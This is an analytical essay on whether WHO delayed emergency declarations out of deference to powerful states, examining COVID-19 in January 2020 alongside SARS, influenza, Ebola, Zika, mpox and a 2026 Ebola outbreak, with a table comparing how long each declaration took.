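Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, told colleagues in the second week of January that it was time to "shift gears" and put more pressure on China. He said this was exactly like SARS, when WHO had endlessly sought updates from China and barely kept its reputation. WHO still lacked a laboratory diagnosis, the age and sex of the patients, and a curve of cases over time. Ryan wanted WHO to do its own analysis of Chinese data on whether the virus spread easily, and argued that this would also best protect China from hasty action by other countries.

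Ryan also compared China with weaker states. He said this "would not happen in Congo", probably with the 2018 Ebola outbreak in mind. He reminded his colleagues that in September 2019 WHO had publicly rebuked Tanzania for not sharing enough about a suspected Ebola outbreak. WHO had stated in its notice that Tanzania had not shared clinical data or the results of its investigations. "We have to be consistent," Ryan said, and warned that WHO would face a lot of blame if something happened.

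WHO never issued a similar rebuke to China that January. This is some of the best evidence that it treated a powerful state more gently, because the two cases were only four months apart, under the same Director-General, and Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, thought them comparable. But this is only one pair of cases, and they differed in one important way. Ryan complained that China was supplying the minimum that the IHR required, which left WHO little to do, and a government that does the legal minimum is harder to accuse in public than one that does less.

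WHO praised China and thanked its government for sharing the genome "immediately", although WHO staff had spent that week asking for data. On 22 January Tedros called Xi's "leadership and intervention" invaluable, according to the Hudson Institute's *Coronavirus Timeline*. After his trip to Beijing, he said he would praise China "again and again". Andrew Bremberg, the American ambassador in Geneva, warned Tedros that he was risking his own reputation and WHO's, according to Western diplomats cited in The New York Times' *In Hunt for Virus Source, W.H.O. Let China Take Charge* (2020).

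AP inferred that WHO officials praised China because they wanted more information from it, and the recordings support this well. Staff discussed how to press for sequences and patient data without angering the authorities, and they worried about losing access and getting Chinese scientists into trouble. While Tedros was in Beijing with a list of requests, Grein told a meeting that either the floodgates would open or there would be no communication. Some of the praise was sincere, since WHO's experts thought Chinese scientists had done very good work in detecting and decoding the virus.

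Still, WHO's praise was deferential, even though its purpose was to get better data. Officials in other health ministries who read that China had immediately shared the genome had reason to think that it was passing on what it knew, and WHO's staff knew that it wasn't. WHO left that out at least partly because of how China might react, and the omission weakened its warning to other governments.

The recordings have limits as evidence. AP could not provide audio or transcripts without exposing its sources, so the public has only the passages AP selected, and WHO declined to answer AP's questions without the audio or transcripts. AP published in June 2020, days after Trump cut ties with WHO and while he was accusing it of colluding with China. Whoever leaked the recordings may have wanted to show WHO as frustrated rather than complicit. But the officials spoke in January, before that accusation,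 and much of what they said embarrassed WHO as well as China.

WHO responded that its leaders and staff had shared information with all member states equally and had held "frank and forthright conversations with governments at all levels". China's health commission and foreign ministry did not comment to AP. Liu Mingzhu, a commission official, had said in May that China had shared information continuously and in an "open, transparent and responsible manner". That claim is hard to reconcile with the secret order of 3 January to laboratories, a copy of which AP saw.

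### Three causes of the lost week

If Tedros had declared the emergency on 23 January, the alarm would have come a week earlier. Missing data, the committee's reading of the criteria and pressure from China could each have caused the delay.

The shortage of data was real. After the first day of the meeting, Tedros said "we need more information" before going further, according to Healio's *WHO delays decision on declaring an emergency over Wuhan coronavirus* (2020). After the second day, the committee said in a statement that the extent of transmission between people was still unclear (WHO, 2020). Two days earlier, China had given WHO's team in Wuhan no way to judge this.

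But the statement also shows that the members knew a lot about the outbreak. China had 557 confirmed cases, of which 17 had been fatal and a quarter were severe. The virus had passed through four generations of patients in Wuhan and two elsewhere, and there were clusters outside the surrounding province of Hubei. An early estimate was that each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 others on average, and an outbreak grows when that number is above 1. Japan, Thailand and South Korea had all reported imported cases. Missing data is therefore a better explanation for why the committee did not meet until 22 January than for why it hesitated once it had met.

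The committee's reading of the criteria is the best-documented cause of the hesitation, because the members put it in writing. Several thought it too early to declare a PHEIC "given its restrictive and binary nature", a concern that the definition of a PHEIC does not mention. They asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, as the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel had done in 2015. On 23 January the committee told governments that more exported cases "may appear in any country", which comes close to saying that the condition on international spread was met.

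When the committee met again a week later, cases had increased significantly, more countries were affected, and the virus had spread between people in three countries outside China (WHO, *Statement on the second meeting*, 2020). Some members seem to have been waiting for the virus to spread within other countries before supporting a declaration, though the IHR do not require this. WHO had made a similar mistake over Ebola. Experts can make this mistake without any pressure, particularly if they fear that a declaration will trigger border closures.

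The evidence of pressure comes mainly from The New York Times, whose reporters used internal documents and interviews with more than 50 health officials, scientists and diplomats. They wrote that "intense lobbying, notably by China" preceded the decision of 23 January. They also reported that China's ambassador in Geneva made clear that his government would see a declaration as a vote of no confidence, but they did not say that he told the committee this, or name the people who heard it. They described the members as "largely insulated from influence", but reported that China presented data to the committee that portrayed the situation as relatively under control, and that half the committee thought a declaration premature.

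China opposed a declaration and let diplomats in Geneva know it, and Tedros and his staff had probably heard this too. No available source shows that any committee member changed sides because of China's opposition. But the committee was evenly divided, so China would have needed only to sway a few members or encourage those who already had doubts.

The committee's statement of 30 January says that the declaration should be seen "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China" and praises the Chinese leadership's commitment to transparency. This reads like an answer to the ambassador's complaint, though the committee may also have wanted to discourage other countries from punishing China with travel bans. According to the Times, all or nearly all the members except the Chinese delegate favoured a declaration by then. China's opposition therefore could not prevent the declaration once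 the other experts agreed on it.

Tedros could have declared the emergency on 23 January without the committee's support. But no Director-General had yet overruled an Emergency Committee, so following its advice was normal and does not by itself suggest deference. His trip to Beijing is more ambiguous, because he may have wanted to secure Xi's cooperation before announcing something that China opposed. If he did wait for the trip, the delay was short, since the committee had offered to meet again in about ten days or sooner and met after seven.

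The evidence that WHO deferred to governments in the declaration itself is weaker for 2020 than for Ebola, where the June memo to Chan recorded the fear of offending them. In the 2020 recordings, WHO staff worry about angering China when they ask for data and speak in public. But in the passages AP quoted, no official gives that as a reason to delay the declaration.

### Collusion, a secret request and Taiwan's email

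For January, the recordings contradict Trump's accusation that WHO colluded with China to hide the extent of the outbreak. WHO officials complained to each other that they could not get information about the outbreak, which they would have had no reason to do if they were helping to conceal it. Galea also rejected China's wish to approve information before WHO passed it to other countries, calling this "not respectful of our responsibilities". WHO's announcement of the Thai case on 13 January prompted Chinese officials to act.

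There is better evidence that WHO concealed concessions to China after the declaration. The committee had twice advised that an international mission help investigate the animal source of the virus. According to the Times, two WHO experts negotiated the mission's terms in Beijing in early February. WHO agreed that the team would not examine China's early response or begin looking for the source, and WHO did not at first secure a visit to Wuhan. Six of the 25 members eventually spent about a day there. WHO repeatedly declined governments' requests to see the terms it had negotiated for its later research into the virus's origins. It told the newspaper that the mission had focused on understanding the outbreak to help all countries prepare. WHO gave up part of what its own advisers had recommended and hid this from other member states, which is serious but far from a joint plan to hide the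 epidemic.

The allegation that Xi personally asked for a delay is much weaker. In May 2020 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported a claim by Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Xi had asked Tedros on 21 January to hold back information about transmission between people and to delay a pandemic warning. WHO called the report "unfounded and untrue" and said the two men had not spoken that day and had never spoken by phone. The BND has not published evidence that would let others check its claim.

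The alleged timing also makes part of the request implausible. Zhong had told the Chinese public on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and WHO said the same on 21 January. Xi would have been asking Tedros to hide something that Chinese state television had already broadcast. Xi could still have asked for a later declaration, and the NYT's account of the ambassador's lobbying makes such a wish believable. But the recordings contain a milder request. After the Wuhan visit, Galea told colleagues that China mainly wanted help telling the public about the transmission "without causing panic".

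Taiwan, which is not a member of WHO because China claims the island, says that WHO ignored its early warning. On 31 December 2019, Taiwan sent WHO an email, which it published in April 2020, mentioning at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan and saying that the patients had been isolated. Taiwanese officials argue that any specialist would have understood from this that the disease might be contagious. WHO replied that the email did not mention transmission between people, and the Independent Panel describes it as a request for further information, prompted by media reports.

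WHO has the better argument on this point. It received the same news by two other routes on the same day and asked China about it the next morning, so the email could have added little even if officials had studied it closely. Taiwan's stronger complaint is about its exclusion from WHO, which limits what Taiwan can learn and contribute in any outbreak.

### What the inquiries could and could not see

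In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked Tedros to arrange an impartial review of the international response. He appointed Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who had been president of Liberia during the Ebola epidemic, to co-chair the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. They chose its other 11 members. One was Joanne Liu, who had urged Chan to declare the Ebola emergency in 2014, and her record suggests that the panel was not simply friendly to WHO. Another was Zhong Nanshan, who had announced in January 2020 that the new virus was spreading between people, so a prominent participant in China's response helped to judge it.

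The panel reviewed WHO's internal documents and correspondence, interviewed officials in China and elsewhere, and took submissions from governments. It had no power to force governments to produce records, so it learned about China's internal decisions only what China and individual witnesses chose to reveal. It did not investigate the origin of the virus, and it said it did not want to assign blame.

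The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found in its interim *Second report on progress* (2021) that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020. The panel also found it "not clear" why the Emergency Committee had not met until the third week of January, or why it had failed to agree.

The final report, four months later, went further. The panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January, the day the committee first met. WHO had alerted countries quickly and mentioned that the disease might spread between people, but the panel thought it could also have told them to assume that it was spreading this way, as they should with any new respiratory pathogen until evidence shows otherwise. The panel blamed the IHR, calling them "a conservative instrument" whose requirements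 for verification and confidentiality held back rapid action.

That explanation is only partly convincing. Confidentiality and verification rules slowed the flow of information in early January, but no rule prevented the committee from recommending a declaration on 22 January, when by the panel's own account the criteria were probably met. In its passage on the declaration, the panel notes that the committee was split but does not explain why, or mention the lobbying that the Times had reported six months earlier. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, by contrast, had named worries about challenging governments as a cause of delay in 2014. The COVID-19 panel may have looked for evidence of pressure and found none, or its members may have preferred to criticise rules rather than people.

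In December 2024 a US House of Representatives subcommittee on the pandemic published a much harsher judgement. It called WHO's response an "abject failure" and said WHO had given in to pressure from the Chinese Communist Party and put China's political interests ahead of its own duties. The House had set up the subcommittee under a Republican majority, and Brad Wenstrup, a Republican from Ohio, chaired it. The subcommittee's Democrats, led by Raul Ruiz of California, issued their own report.

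The subcommittee could demand documents and testimony from people in the United States, which gave it strong powers to investigate American health agencies, but it could not compel WHO's staff in Geneva or officials in China to testify. It therefore had less direct access than the Independent Panel to what happened inside WHO in January 2020, although it reached a more definite conclusion about motive. The earlier report by Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had likewise found it "beyond doubt" that the Chinese authorities had engaged in a cover-up. The secret order to laboratories and the unannounced emergency level support much of that charge, but they do not show that WHO delayed the declaration at China's request.

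Both inquiries had sponsors with an interest in the findings. Tedros chose the leaders of a review of his own decisions, and the American politicians came from a country whose own government had responded slowly and blamed WHO for the result. Both inquiries agree that the alarm should have been stronger or earlier. The committee's statements and AP's recordings are better evidence of the reasons for the delay than either inquiry's verdict.

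### The lost month after the alarm

Only a minority of countries began comprehensive measures after the declaration on 30 January. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* reported that Clark told WHO's Executive Board in January 2021 that many had taken "minimal action". The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month", in which countries could still have curbed the epidemic. On 4 February Tedros told member states that China had reported 20,471 confirmed cases and that there were 176 in 24 other countries, so containment outside China still looked possible.

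The panel gave two reasons. Governments did not fully understand the threat or know how to respond to it, and while its seriousness was uncertain, waiting seemed less burdensome than acting. WHO's defenders can fairly say that it tried to make the danger plain. The New York Times' *W.H.O., Now Trump's Scapegoat, Warned About Coronavirus Early and Often* (2020) describes almost daily briefings from 22 January in which Tedros told the world to take the outbreak seriously. But in the same weeks he also praised China's success in limiting the spread to other countries, which may have reassured governments looking for a reason to wait.

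Many governments acted only in March, after WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic on the 11th. The word had no legal meaning in the IHR at the time, and WHO had declared a formal emergency almost six weeks earlier, on 30 January. By 11 March there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, and many governments were seeing the disease spread at home or their hospitals begin to fill. Because the response to the 30 January declaration was so weak, declaring the emergency on 23 January would probably have changed little in most countries, though it would have given the few that did act early another week to prepare.

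## Comparing WHO's alarms from SARS in 2003 to Ebola in 2026

If WHO spares powerful states, its alarms should come later when an outbreak begins in one of them. A fair test is to compare every emergency since the current IHR took effect in 2007, though the sample is small. Comparing only the 2014 Ebola epidemic with COVID-19 isn't enough, because they also differed in the disease, the Director-General and what WHO knew. Directors-General have declared nine PHEICs since 2007. They also convened committees over MERS, yellow fever in 2016, and a short Ebola outbreak in the Congolese province of Équateur in 2018, but declared none of these three events a PHEIC. Hemmat et al. (2025), who analysed the committees' public statements, list all three.

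The table shows the days between the first report to reach WHO and the declaration, and the Emergency Committee meetings held up to the day of the declaration.

| Event | Declared | Days from first notice | Committee meetings | Followed the committee? | Main affected states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 25 April 2009 | About 14 | 1 | Yes | Mexico (middling), United States (great power) |
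| Polio | 5 May 2014 | No clear start | 1 | Yes | Pakistan (regional power), Syria and Cameroon (weak) |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 1 | Yes | Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone (very weak) |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | About 94 | 1 | Yes | Brazil (regional power) |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 350 | 4 | Yes | Democratic Republic of the Congo (weak) |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | 2 | Yes | China (great power) |
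| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 77 | 2 | No | United States and Western Europe (strong) |
| Mpox | 14 August 2024 | No clear start | 1 | Yes | Democratic Republic of the Congo and neighbours (weak) |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | 17 May 2026 | 12 | 0 | It agreed two days later | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda (weak) |
| MERS | Never | Not applicable | 10 | Yes | Saudi Arabia, South Korea (rich) |

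Some of the starting dates are debatable. The count for influenza begins when WHO first asked Mexico about an outbreak of respiratory illness, but it would be a week if it began when the United States reported its own cases. The count for Zika begins in late October 2015, when Brazil reported an unusual number of birth defects, because those defects were the reason for the declaration. Counting from May, when Brazil found the virus itself, would make the wait about nine months. Polio and mpox had both been spreading for decades, so there is no single report to count from.

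### SARS and an alarm without legal authority

Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway who led WHO from 1998 to 2003, had much weaker legal powers than the Directors-General in the table. The IHR of 1969 required states to notify WHO only of cholera, plague, yellow fever and smallpox. David Heymann, who ran WHO's work on communicable diseases during SARS, recalled in *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit*, the record of a 2022 conference, that some states did not report even these, partly to avoid sanctions that would hurt their economies. SARS was a new disease, so no rule required China to report it or authorised WHO to issue warnings about it.

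The first patients fell ill in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. Rumours of a deadly pneumonia reached WHO on 10 February 2003, and China confirmed an outbreak the next day. On 12 March WHO issued a global alert about severe pneumonia in Hong Kong and Vietnam, and three days later Brundtland called SARS a worldwide threat. On 2 April WHO advised travellers to postpone unnecessary trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, which it had never done before over an outbreak. Brundtland said publicly that China should have let foreign experts help sooner. After WHO's team in Beijing questioned the city's figures, the government raised its count there from 37 cases to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor.

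Brundtland and Tedros differed in their willingness to criticise China, not in how quickly they raised the alarm. She criticised China openly, while he did not and praised it in January 2020, and people often cite her conduct to criticise his. But her alert came 30 days after the first rumours of SARS reached WHO, the same time Tedros took to declare COVID-19 an emergency, and in 2020 WHO had sent its first notice to governments within a week.

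Brundtland had advantages in 2003 that Tedros lacked in 2020. By mid-March 2003, hospitals in Hanoi, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto were treating patients, and a WHO doctor in Hanoi had examined some of them, so China could not cut off WHO's information by refusing to cooperate. In early January 2020, nearly every known patient was in Wuhan. Brundtland had also announced in 2002 that she would not seek a second term, and China was much poorer and had less influence in Geneva in 2003 than in 2020. Any of these could explain her boldness, and one case isn't enough to tell which did.

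On 23 April 2003, WHO also offended Canada, a rich democracy, by advising against unnecessary travel to Toronto. Canadian politicians protested and sent a delegation to Geneva, and WHO withdrew the advice within a week, citing better control of the outbreak. Canada's pressure may have shortened the warning, but it did not stop WHO from issuing it.

In May 2003 the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to use unofficial reports and to alert the world when necessary, as Brundtland had already done. In 2005 states wrote much of this into the IHR, which gave her successors firmer authority to sound an alarm but also newly required them to consult the affected state first.

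### Influenza in 2009 and the charge of a false alarm

Margaret Chan made the first declaration under the new rules. On 25 April 2009 she convened the Emergency Committee and declared a PHEIC the same day, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* reports that the members met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene them. They advised a declaration, though they said they needed more information about how the virus was spreading.

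WHO raised the alarm quickly even though a great power, the United States, was among the first countries affected. But the United States had reported its own cases and declared a public health emergency at home the day after WHO's announcement, so Chan was not defying the US government. Mexico had more to lose than the United States, and other countries did cancel flights and ban pork.

Most of the later criticism concerned Chan's separate decision on 11 June to raise WHO's pandemic scale to its top level, phase 6, which activated vaccine contracts that several governments had signed. The disease turned out milder than many had feared. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German politician who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, accused drug makers of influencing WHO. In June 2010 an investigation in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found that manufacturers had paid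 some of the experts who helped write WHO's earlier guidance on pandemic drugs. WHO had also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret to shield them from pressure, so outsiders could not check the members' ties to industry until WHO released the names in August 2010.

A review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, answered the charges in May 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, and noted that no critic had produced any direct evidence. But it faulted WHO for hiding the names, handling conflicts of interest poorly, and confusing people about whether a pandemic had to be severe. WHO had arranged this review of itself, as it later did for Ebola and COVID-19, so the committee's conclusion about motives deserves some caution. Still, the timing counts in Chan's favour, because nobody could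 yet know in April how deadly the virus was. Research led by the US CDC later estimated that it had killed about 280,000 people in its first year.

Here, legislators and journalists in rich countries put pressure on WHO after the decision, criticizing it for raising too strong an alarm. This criticism may have had a lasting effect. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel listed it among the causes of the delay in 2014, so a Director-General can become slower to warn about an outbreak in a weak state because of an earlier dispute with powerful ones.

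### Ebola in eastern Congo and the committees' reasoning

The longest wait in the table was for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), one of the world's poorest countries. The DRC announced the outbreak, in its eastern provinces, on 1 August 2018. The Emergency Committee met in October 2018 and April 2019 and advised against a declaration both times. In June 2019 the virus reached Uganda, where a five-year-old boy and his grandmother died. The committee met a third time and concluded that the outbreak was an emergency for the DRC and the region but did not meet all the criteria for a PHEIC, as Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern* reported.

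This is hard to reconcile with the IHR. According to Hemmat et al., the members called the outbreak an extraordinary event with a risk of international spread, and said that the Ugandan cases "constitute international spread of disease". They still advised against a declaration, partly because they thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. More than 1,600 people had died by the time they changed their minds in July, after doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city of about two million on the border with Rwanda. They also hoped that a declaration would make the world "take notice", which is not one of the criteria.

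The DRC's health minister accepted the decision but said he hoped it did not result from pressure by groups that wanted to raise money. Aid organisations and donors did have an interest in an alarm, while the government feared closed borders. Nobody has published evidence that the government's fears swayed the committee. The members' stated reasoning explains the delay well enough, because they considered whether a declaration would be useful, whereas the IHR define a PHEIC by the danger.

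Sylvie Briand had reasoned the same way in June 2014, when she wrote that declaring an emergency would not help. Jee (2020), in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*, wrote as a member of that committee that one purpose of the declaration was to make countries with weak health systems prepare promptly. Treating a declaration as a tool is sensible in many ways, since a declaration that did only harm would be hard to defend. But it also lets a committee consider how governments will react, which could easily lead it to spare a government. A committee that asked only whether the three conditions in Article 1 were met would have less room to do so.

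### What researchers found in the committees' statements

Several research teams have looked for a pattern in how the committees apply the criteria. Mullen et al. (2020) examined 66 committee statements, from the 2009 influenza pandemic to the first months of COVID-19, and recorded which criteria each statement used to justify the advice. Hemmat et al. summarise the study as finding that committees often failed to say which criteria an event had met, or why.

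Hemmat et al. extended this work to 101 statements from ten committees, covering April 2009 to November 2023. One author read every statement and labelled its recurring arguments by hand, drawing the labels from the text rather than a fixed list. The whole team then agreed on the broader themes. They left out press conferences, where the information depends on what journalists ask.

They found that committees had used the same arguments inconsistently. The MERS committee advised against a declaration partly because nobody had established that the virus was spreading between people in the community. In January 2020 a committee knew that the new coronavirus was spreading between people but at first did not advise a declaration. The reasons for declaring influenza an emergency omit the word "extraordinary", which is part of the legal definition, but the committee relied on that word when ending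 the emergency. Since COVID-19, statements have become longer and explained the three conditions more carefully.

The treatment of missing information is perhaps the most revealing example. In 2009 the committee advised a declaration despite gaps in the data. In 2016 "considerable gaps in knowledge" about Zika were a reason to declare, but in January 2020 gaps in the data were a reason to wait. Favouritism towards important states does not fully explain the difference, because Brazil had much to lose from the Zika declaration, which came six months before it was due to host the Olympic Games. But when missing information can justify either decision, a committee that wants to avoid offence will always have a respectable reason to wait.

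In *Declaring a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2021), the lawyer Mark Eccleston-Turner and the political scientist Clare Wenham compared declared and undeclared events with the text of the IHR. They argue that both law and politics shaped decisions about whether to declare an emergency, and that committees relied on considerations that are not in the treaty.

These studies make a strong case that the committees have been inconsistent, but that is weak evidence that they deferred to governments. WHO assembles a new committee for each event, and different experts would probably disagree about a vague definition even if no government cared about the result. The committees' statements are also public documents that WHO's staff help prepare. Researchers who code them can find only the arguments that members were willing to publish, which would be unlikely to include a fear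 of offending China.

### Mpox and the limits of the committee's authority

In July 2022 Tedros became the first Director-General to declare an emergency without his committee's support. Britain had reported a case of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, in early May, and the virus spread quickly through Europe and the Americas, mainly among men who have sex with men. The committee advised against a declaration in June. It met again on 21 July but could not agree, and Tedros told reporters that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported it. Opponents pointed out that few patients became severely ill and that most cases were in one group, which a declaration might stigmatise. Tedros decided that the outbreak met the criteria and declared an emergency on 23 July, when WHO had counted more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries.

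The episode shows that a Director-General can use the independence that Article 12 gives the office. It is weaker evidence of independence from states, because Tedros overruled a group of scientists, who could not cut WHO's budget as governments could. The most affected governments, mostly American and European, were already buying vaccines, and none campaigned publicly against an alarm.

Mpox had been killing people in Central and West Africa for decades, but no Director-General convened an Emergency Committee over it until it reached rich countries. The 2022 outbreak did differ, because the virus was spreading between people in dozens of countries where it had never circulated. Even so, the delay suggests that a powerful state might distort WHO's alarms by attracting attention to itself as well as by suppressing it.

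Two years later, on 13 August 2024, the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, declared mpox a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security after a new strain had spread from the DRC to four neighbouring countries. Tedros declared a PHEIC the next day on his committee's advice. Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* calls this a significant moment in global health governance, and *From PHEIC to PHECs* treats the continental declaration as a way for Africa to reclaim agency from WHO's committees.

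Africa CDC probably did not cause WHO's declaration, since Tedros had announced almost a week earlier that he would convene the committee. At most, it made refusing more awkward for WHO, which is part of the case for rival alarms. Experts said at the time that WHO's declaration did little to bring tests, medicines and vaccines to the affected countries quickly, according to AP's *WHO declares global health emergency over Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda* (2026). In the next emergency, WHO declared first, while Africa CDC was still consulting its experts, according to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026), a statement from a secretariat that promotes faster development of vaccines and tests.

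### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

That emergency began with an alert on 5 May 2026 about an unknown and often fatal illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the DRC's north-eastern province of Ituri. Four health workers there had died within four days, according to WHO (2026). The provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola kit, and all were negative. The kit detects the common Zaire species of the virus, but Bundibugyo virus, a rarer species with no approved vaccine or treatment, caused this outbreak. Anderson (2026) reported in *WHO* that the samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, to the only laboratory in the country that could identify it. That laboratory found the virus in eight of 13 samples, and the DRC declared an outbreak on 15 May.

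Uganda confirmed a case on the same day, in a man who had died in a Kampala hospital after travelling from the DRC. A second traveller, with no apparent link to the first, tested positive in Kampala on 16 May. Tedros consulted the health ministers of both countries and declared a PHEIC early on 17 May, though WHO's outbreak notice dates the decision to 16 May. WHO (2026) noted that this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening the Emergency Committee. The declaration came two days after laboratory confirmation and 12 days after the first alert.

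In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros went through the legal conditions one at a time. He judged the event extraordinary partly because there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, health workers were dying, and fighting and migration made control harder. The high share of positive tests also counted because it pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected, so this time uncertainty about the true number of cases was a reason to act. The two cases in Kampala met the condition on international spread. Countries also needed to work together to find the extent of the outbreak and control it.

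In its haste, WHO first reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, which AP repeated. WHO corrected its statement when a further test came back negative. The mistake did not affect the decision, because the Ugandan cases were enough to establish international spread.

The Emergency Committee met on 19 May and agreed that the event was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Its members were reviewing a decision that was already public, so disagreeing would have been a rebuke to Tedros. This order of events reduces the committee's power to delay a declaration and its value as an independent check.

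WHO could move this quickly because both affected governments agreed that there was an emergency. Tedros thanked them for their "frankness" about the risk to other countries. Without their consent, he would have had to consult the committee first, so the May 2026 case offers little evidence of how WHO would treat a government that refuses.

WHO's alarm was fast only if measured from when WHO learned of the outbreak. The first known patient had fallen ill on 24 April. WHO described a "four-week detection gap" before laboratory confirmation, although the dates it gave are only 19 days apart. Later evidence suggests that the gap was much longer. On 20 May Anaïs Legand, a WHO specialist, said that the outbreak had probably started a couple of months earlier. The Standard's *Ebola may have been spreading in DRC weeks before it was detected* (2026) describes a clinical review in the *New England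 Journal of Medicine* that puts the start several weeks before detection. It adds that investigators were examining a February funeral in Mongbwalu, attended by more than 80 people, as a possible but unconfirmed source. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) also faults the Congolese authorities' response.

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that Rubio might not understand the IHR, under which WHO supports national surveillance but does not replace it. Tedros had a good case, since WHO had received its first alert only on 5 May, and the wrong test had then caused a delay of several days. But when reporters repeatedly asked whether American funding cuts had helped the outbreak go unnoticed, he declined to say so and warned against jumping to conclusions. He may have been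 avoiding another quarrel with Washington, or he may equally have been right, because his staff said the problem was the type of test and not a shortage of supplies.

WHO advised every country to keep its borders open, but within days the United States barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of those countries for 90 days, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026). These restrictions penalised the two governments that had been frank about their outbreak. Other governments will have noticed, and the next health minister whom a Director-General consults may be less willing to agree.

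The epidemic kept growing after the early declaration. By 12 August the DRC had reported 4,665 confirmed cases and 2,184 deaths, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) called it the country's largest Ebola outbreak ever and the fastest-growing anywhere. The committee met again on 18 August. Its members praised Uganda, which had found no new cases since 16 July, but WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records their "grave concern" about the growth in the DRC. Tedros accepted their advice that the epidemic was still a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

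The outbreak had passed 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in eight provinces when the WHO Director-General opened the third meeting on 17 November, according to WHO (2026). RTTNews' *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026) reported that he kept the emergency in force and issued new recommendations on 25 November. These call for faster trials of vaccines and treatments, faster diagnosis, more effort in newly affected areas, and closer checks by other countries on travellers who may have been exposed.

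### Whether delay follows power

Seven of the nine emergencies have a usable starting date. The average wait for a declaration was about 40 days in the three that mainly affected strong states (influenza, COVID-19 and mpox in 2022) and about 167 days in the three that affected weak states (the Ebola emergencies of 2014, 2019 and 2026). Zika in Brazil falls between the two. On these figures, WHO has been slower to raise the alarm about weak states, whereas the usual charge predicts that it would be slower about strong ones.

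These figures support only tentative conclusions. With three cases in each group, there are 20 ways to divide the six waits between strong and weak states, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in 20. The separation here is not perfect, because the shortest wait concerned the DRC and Uganda. Removing the 2019 emergency would cut the average wait for weak states from 167 days to 75.

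The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to power. Influenza and COVID-19 spread through the air and crossed borders within weeks, while Ebola needs close contact and usually stays within a region. A neutral committee would therefore probably have declared emergencies for influenza and COVID-19 sooner than for Ebola. All three Ebola decisions, whether slow or fast, concerned outbreaks in a region with few laboratories, where WHO often learns late how large an outbreak is.

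It would be fairer to measure delay from when an event first met the legal conditions for an emergency, though people disagree about when that was. The Independent Panel thought that COVID-19 probably qualified by 22 January 2020, eight days before the declaration. Some commentators think the West African epidemic qualified in March 2014, more than four months before its declaration. In eastern Congo, at least five weeks passed between the first Ugandan cases and the declaration. China still gained the least delay by this measure. But the measure leaves out the first three weeks of January 2020, when China was withholding the data WHO needed to judge the outbreak. A powerful state may be better able to control what WHO learns, and how politely WHO speaks about that state, than to delay a declaration.

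The charge of political pressure fits MERS better. WHO learned of the virus in September 2012, Chan first convened the committee ten months later, and after ten meetings she had not declared an emergency. Saudi Arabia, where most of the cases occurred, is rich and hosts the yearly pilgrimage to Mecca. Yet the members had a medical reason to advise against a declaration, since most known transmission took place in hospitals. Committees also advised against declaring emergencies over yellow fever in Angola and the DRC and over Ebola in Équateur, which affected much poorer governments.

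A Director-General's prospects of re-appointment might explain some of the variation. Before governments re-elected him in May 2022, Tedros waited 350 days over Ebola and followed a divided committee over COVID-19. Afterwards, he overruled one committee and acted before another had met. Brundtland, who was not seeking another term, was also bold. Chan doesn't fit this pattern, because she acted fastest in her first term, over influenza, and slowest in her second, over Ebola. Tedros may also have changed because of harsh criticism that he was slow in 2020.

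Any such comparison also misses outbreaks for which nobody convened a committee. Cholera killed about 10,000 people in Haiti after UN peacekeepers brought it there in 2010, but none of the ten committees that Hemmat et al. studied was about that outbreak. If WHO ever deferred to a state so completely that it never convened a committee, researchers would have no statement to code or wait to measure.

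Most of the table is irrelevant to a body that might have to warn about the United States or China. The weak states could threaten WHO with little except withholding their data. The United States in 2009 and the Western governments in 2022 did not oppose an alarm. COVID-19 was the only case in which a great power wanted to avoid an alarm, and the disputed delay in that case was one week.

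## Research on why a secretariat delays or speaks

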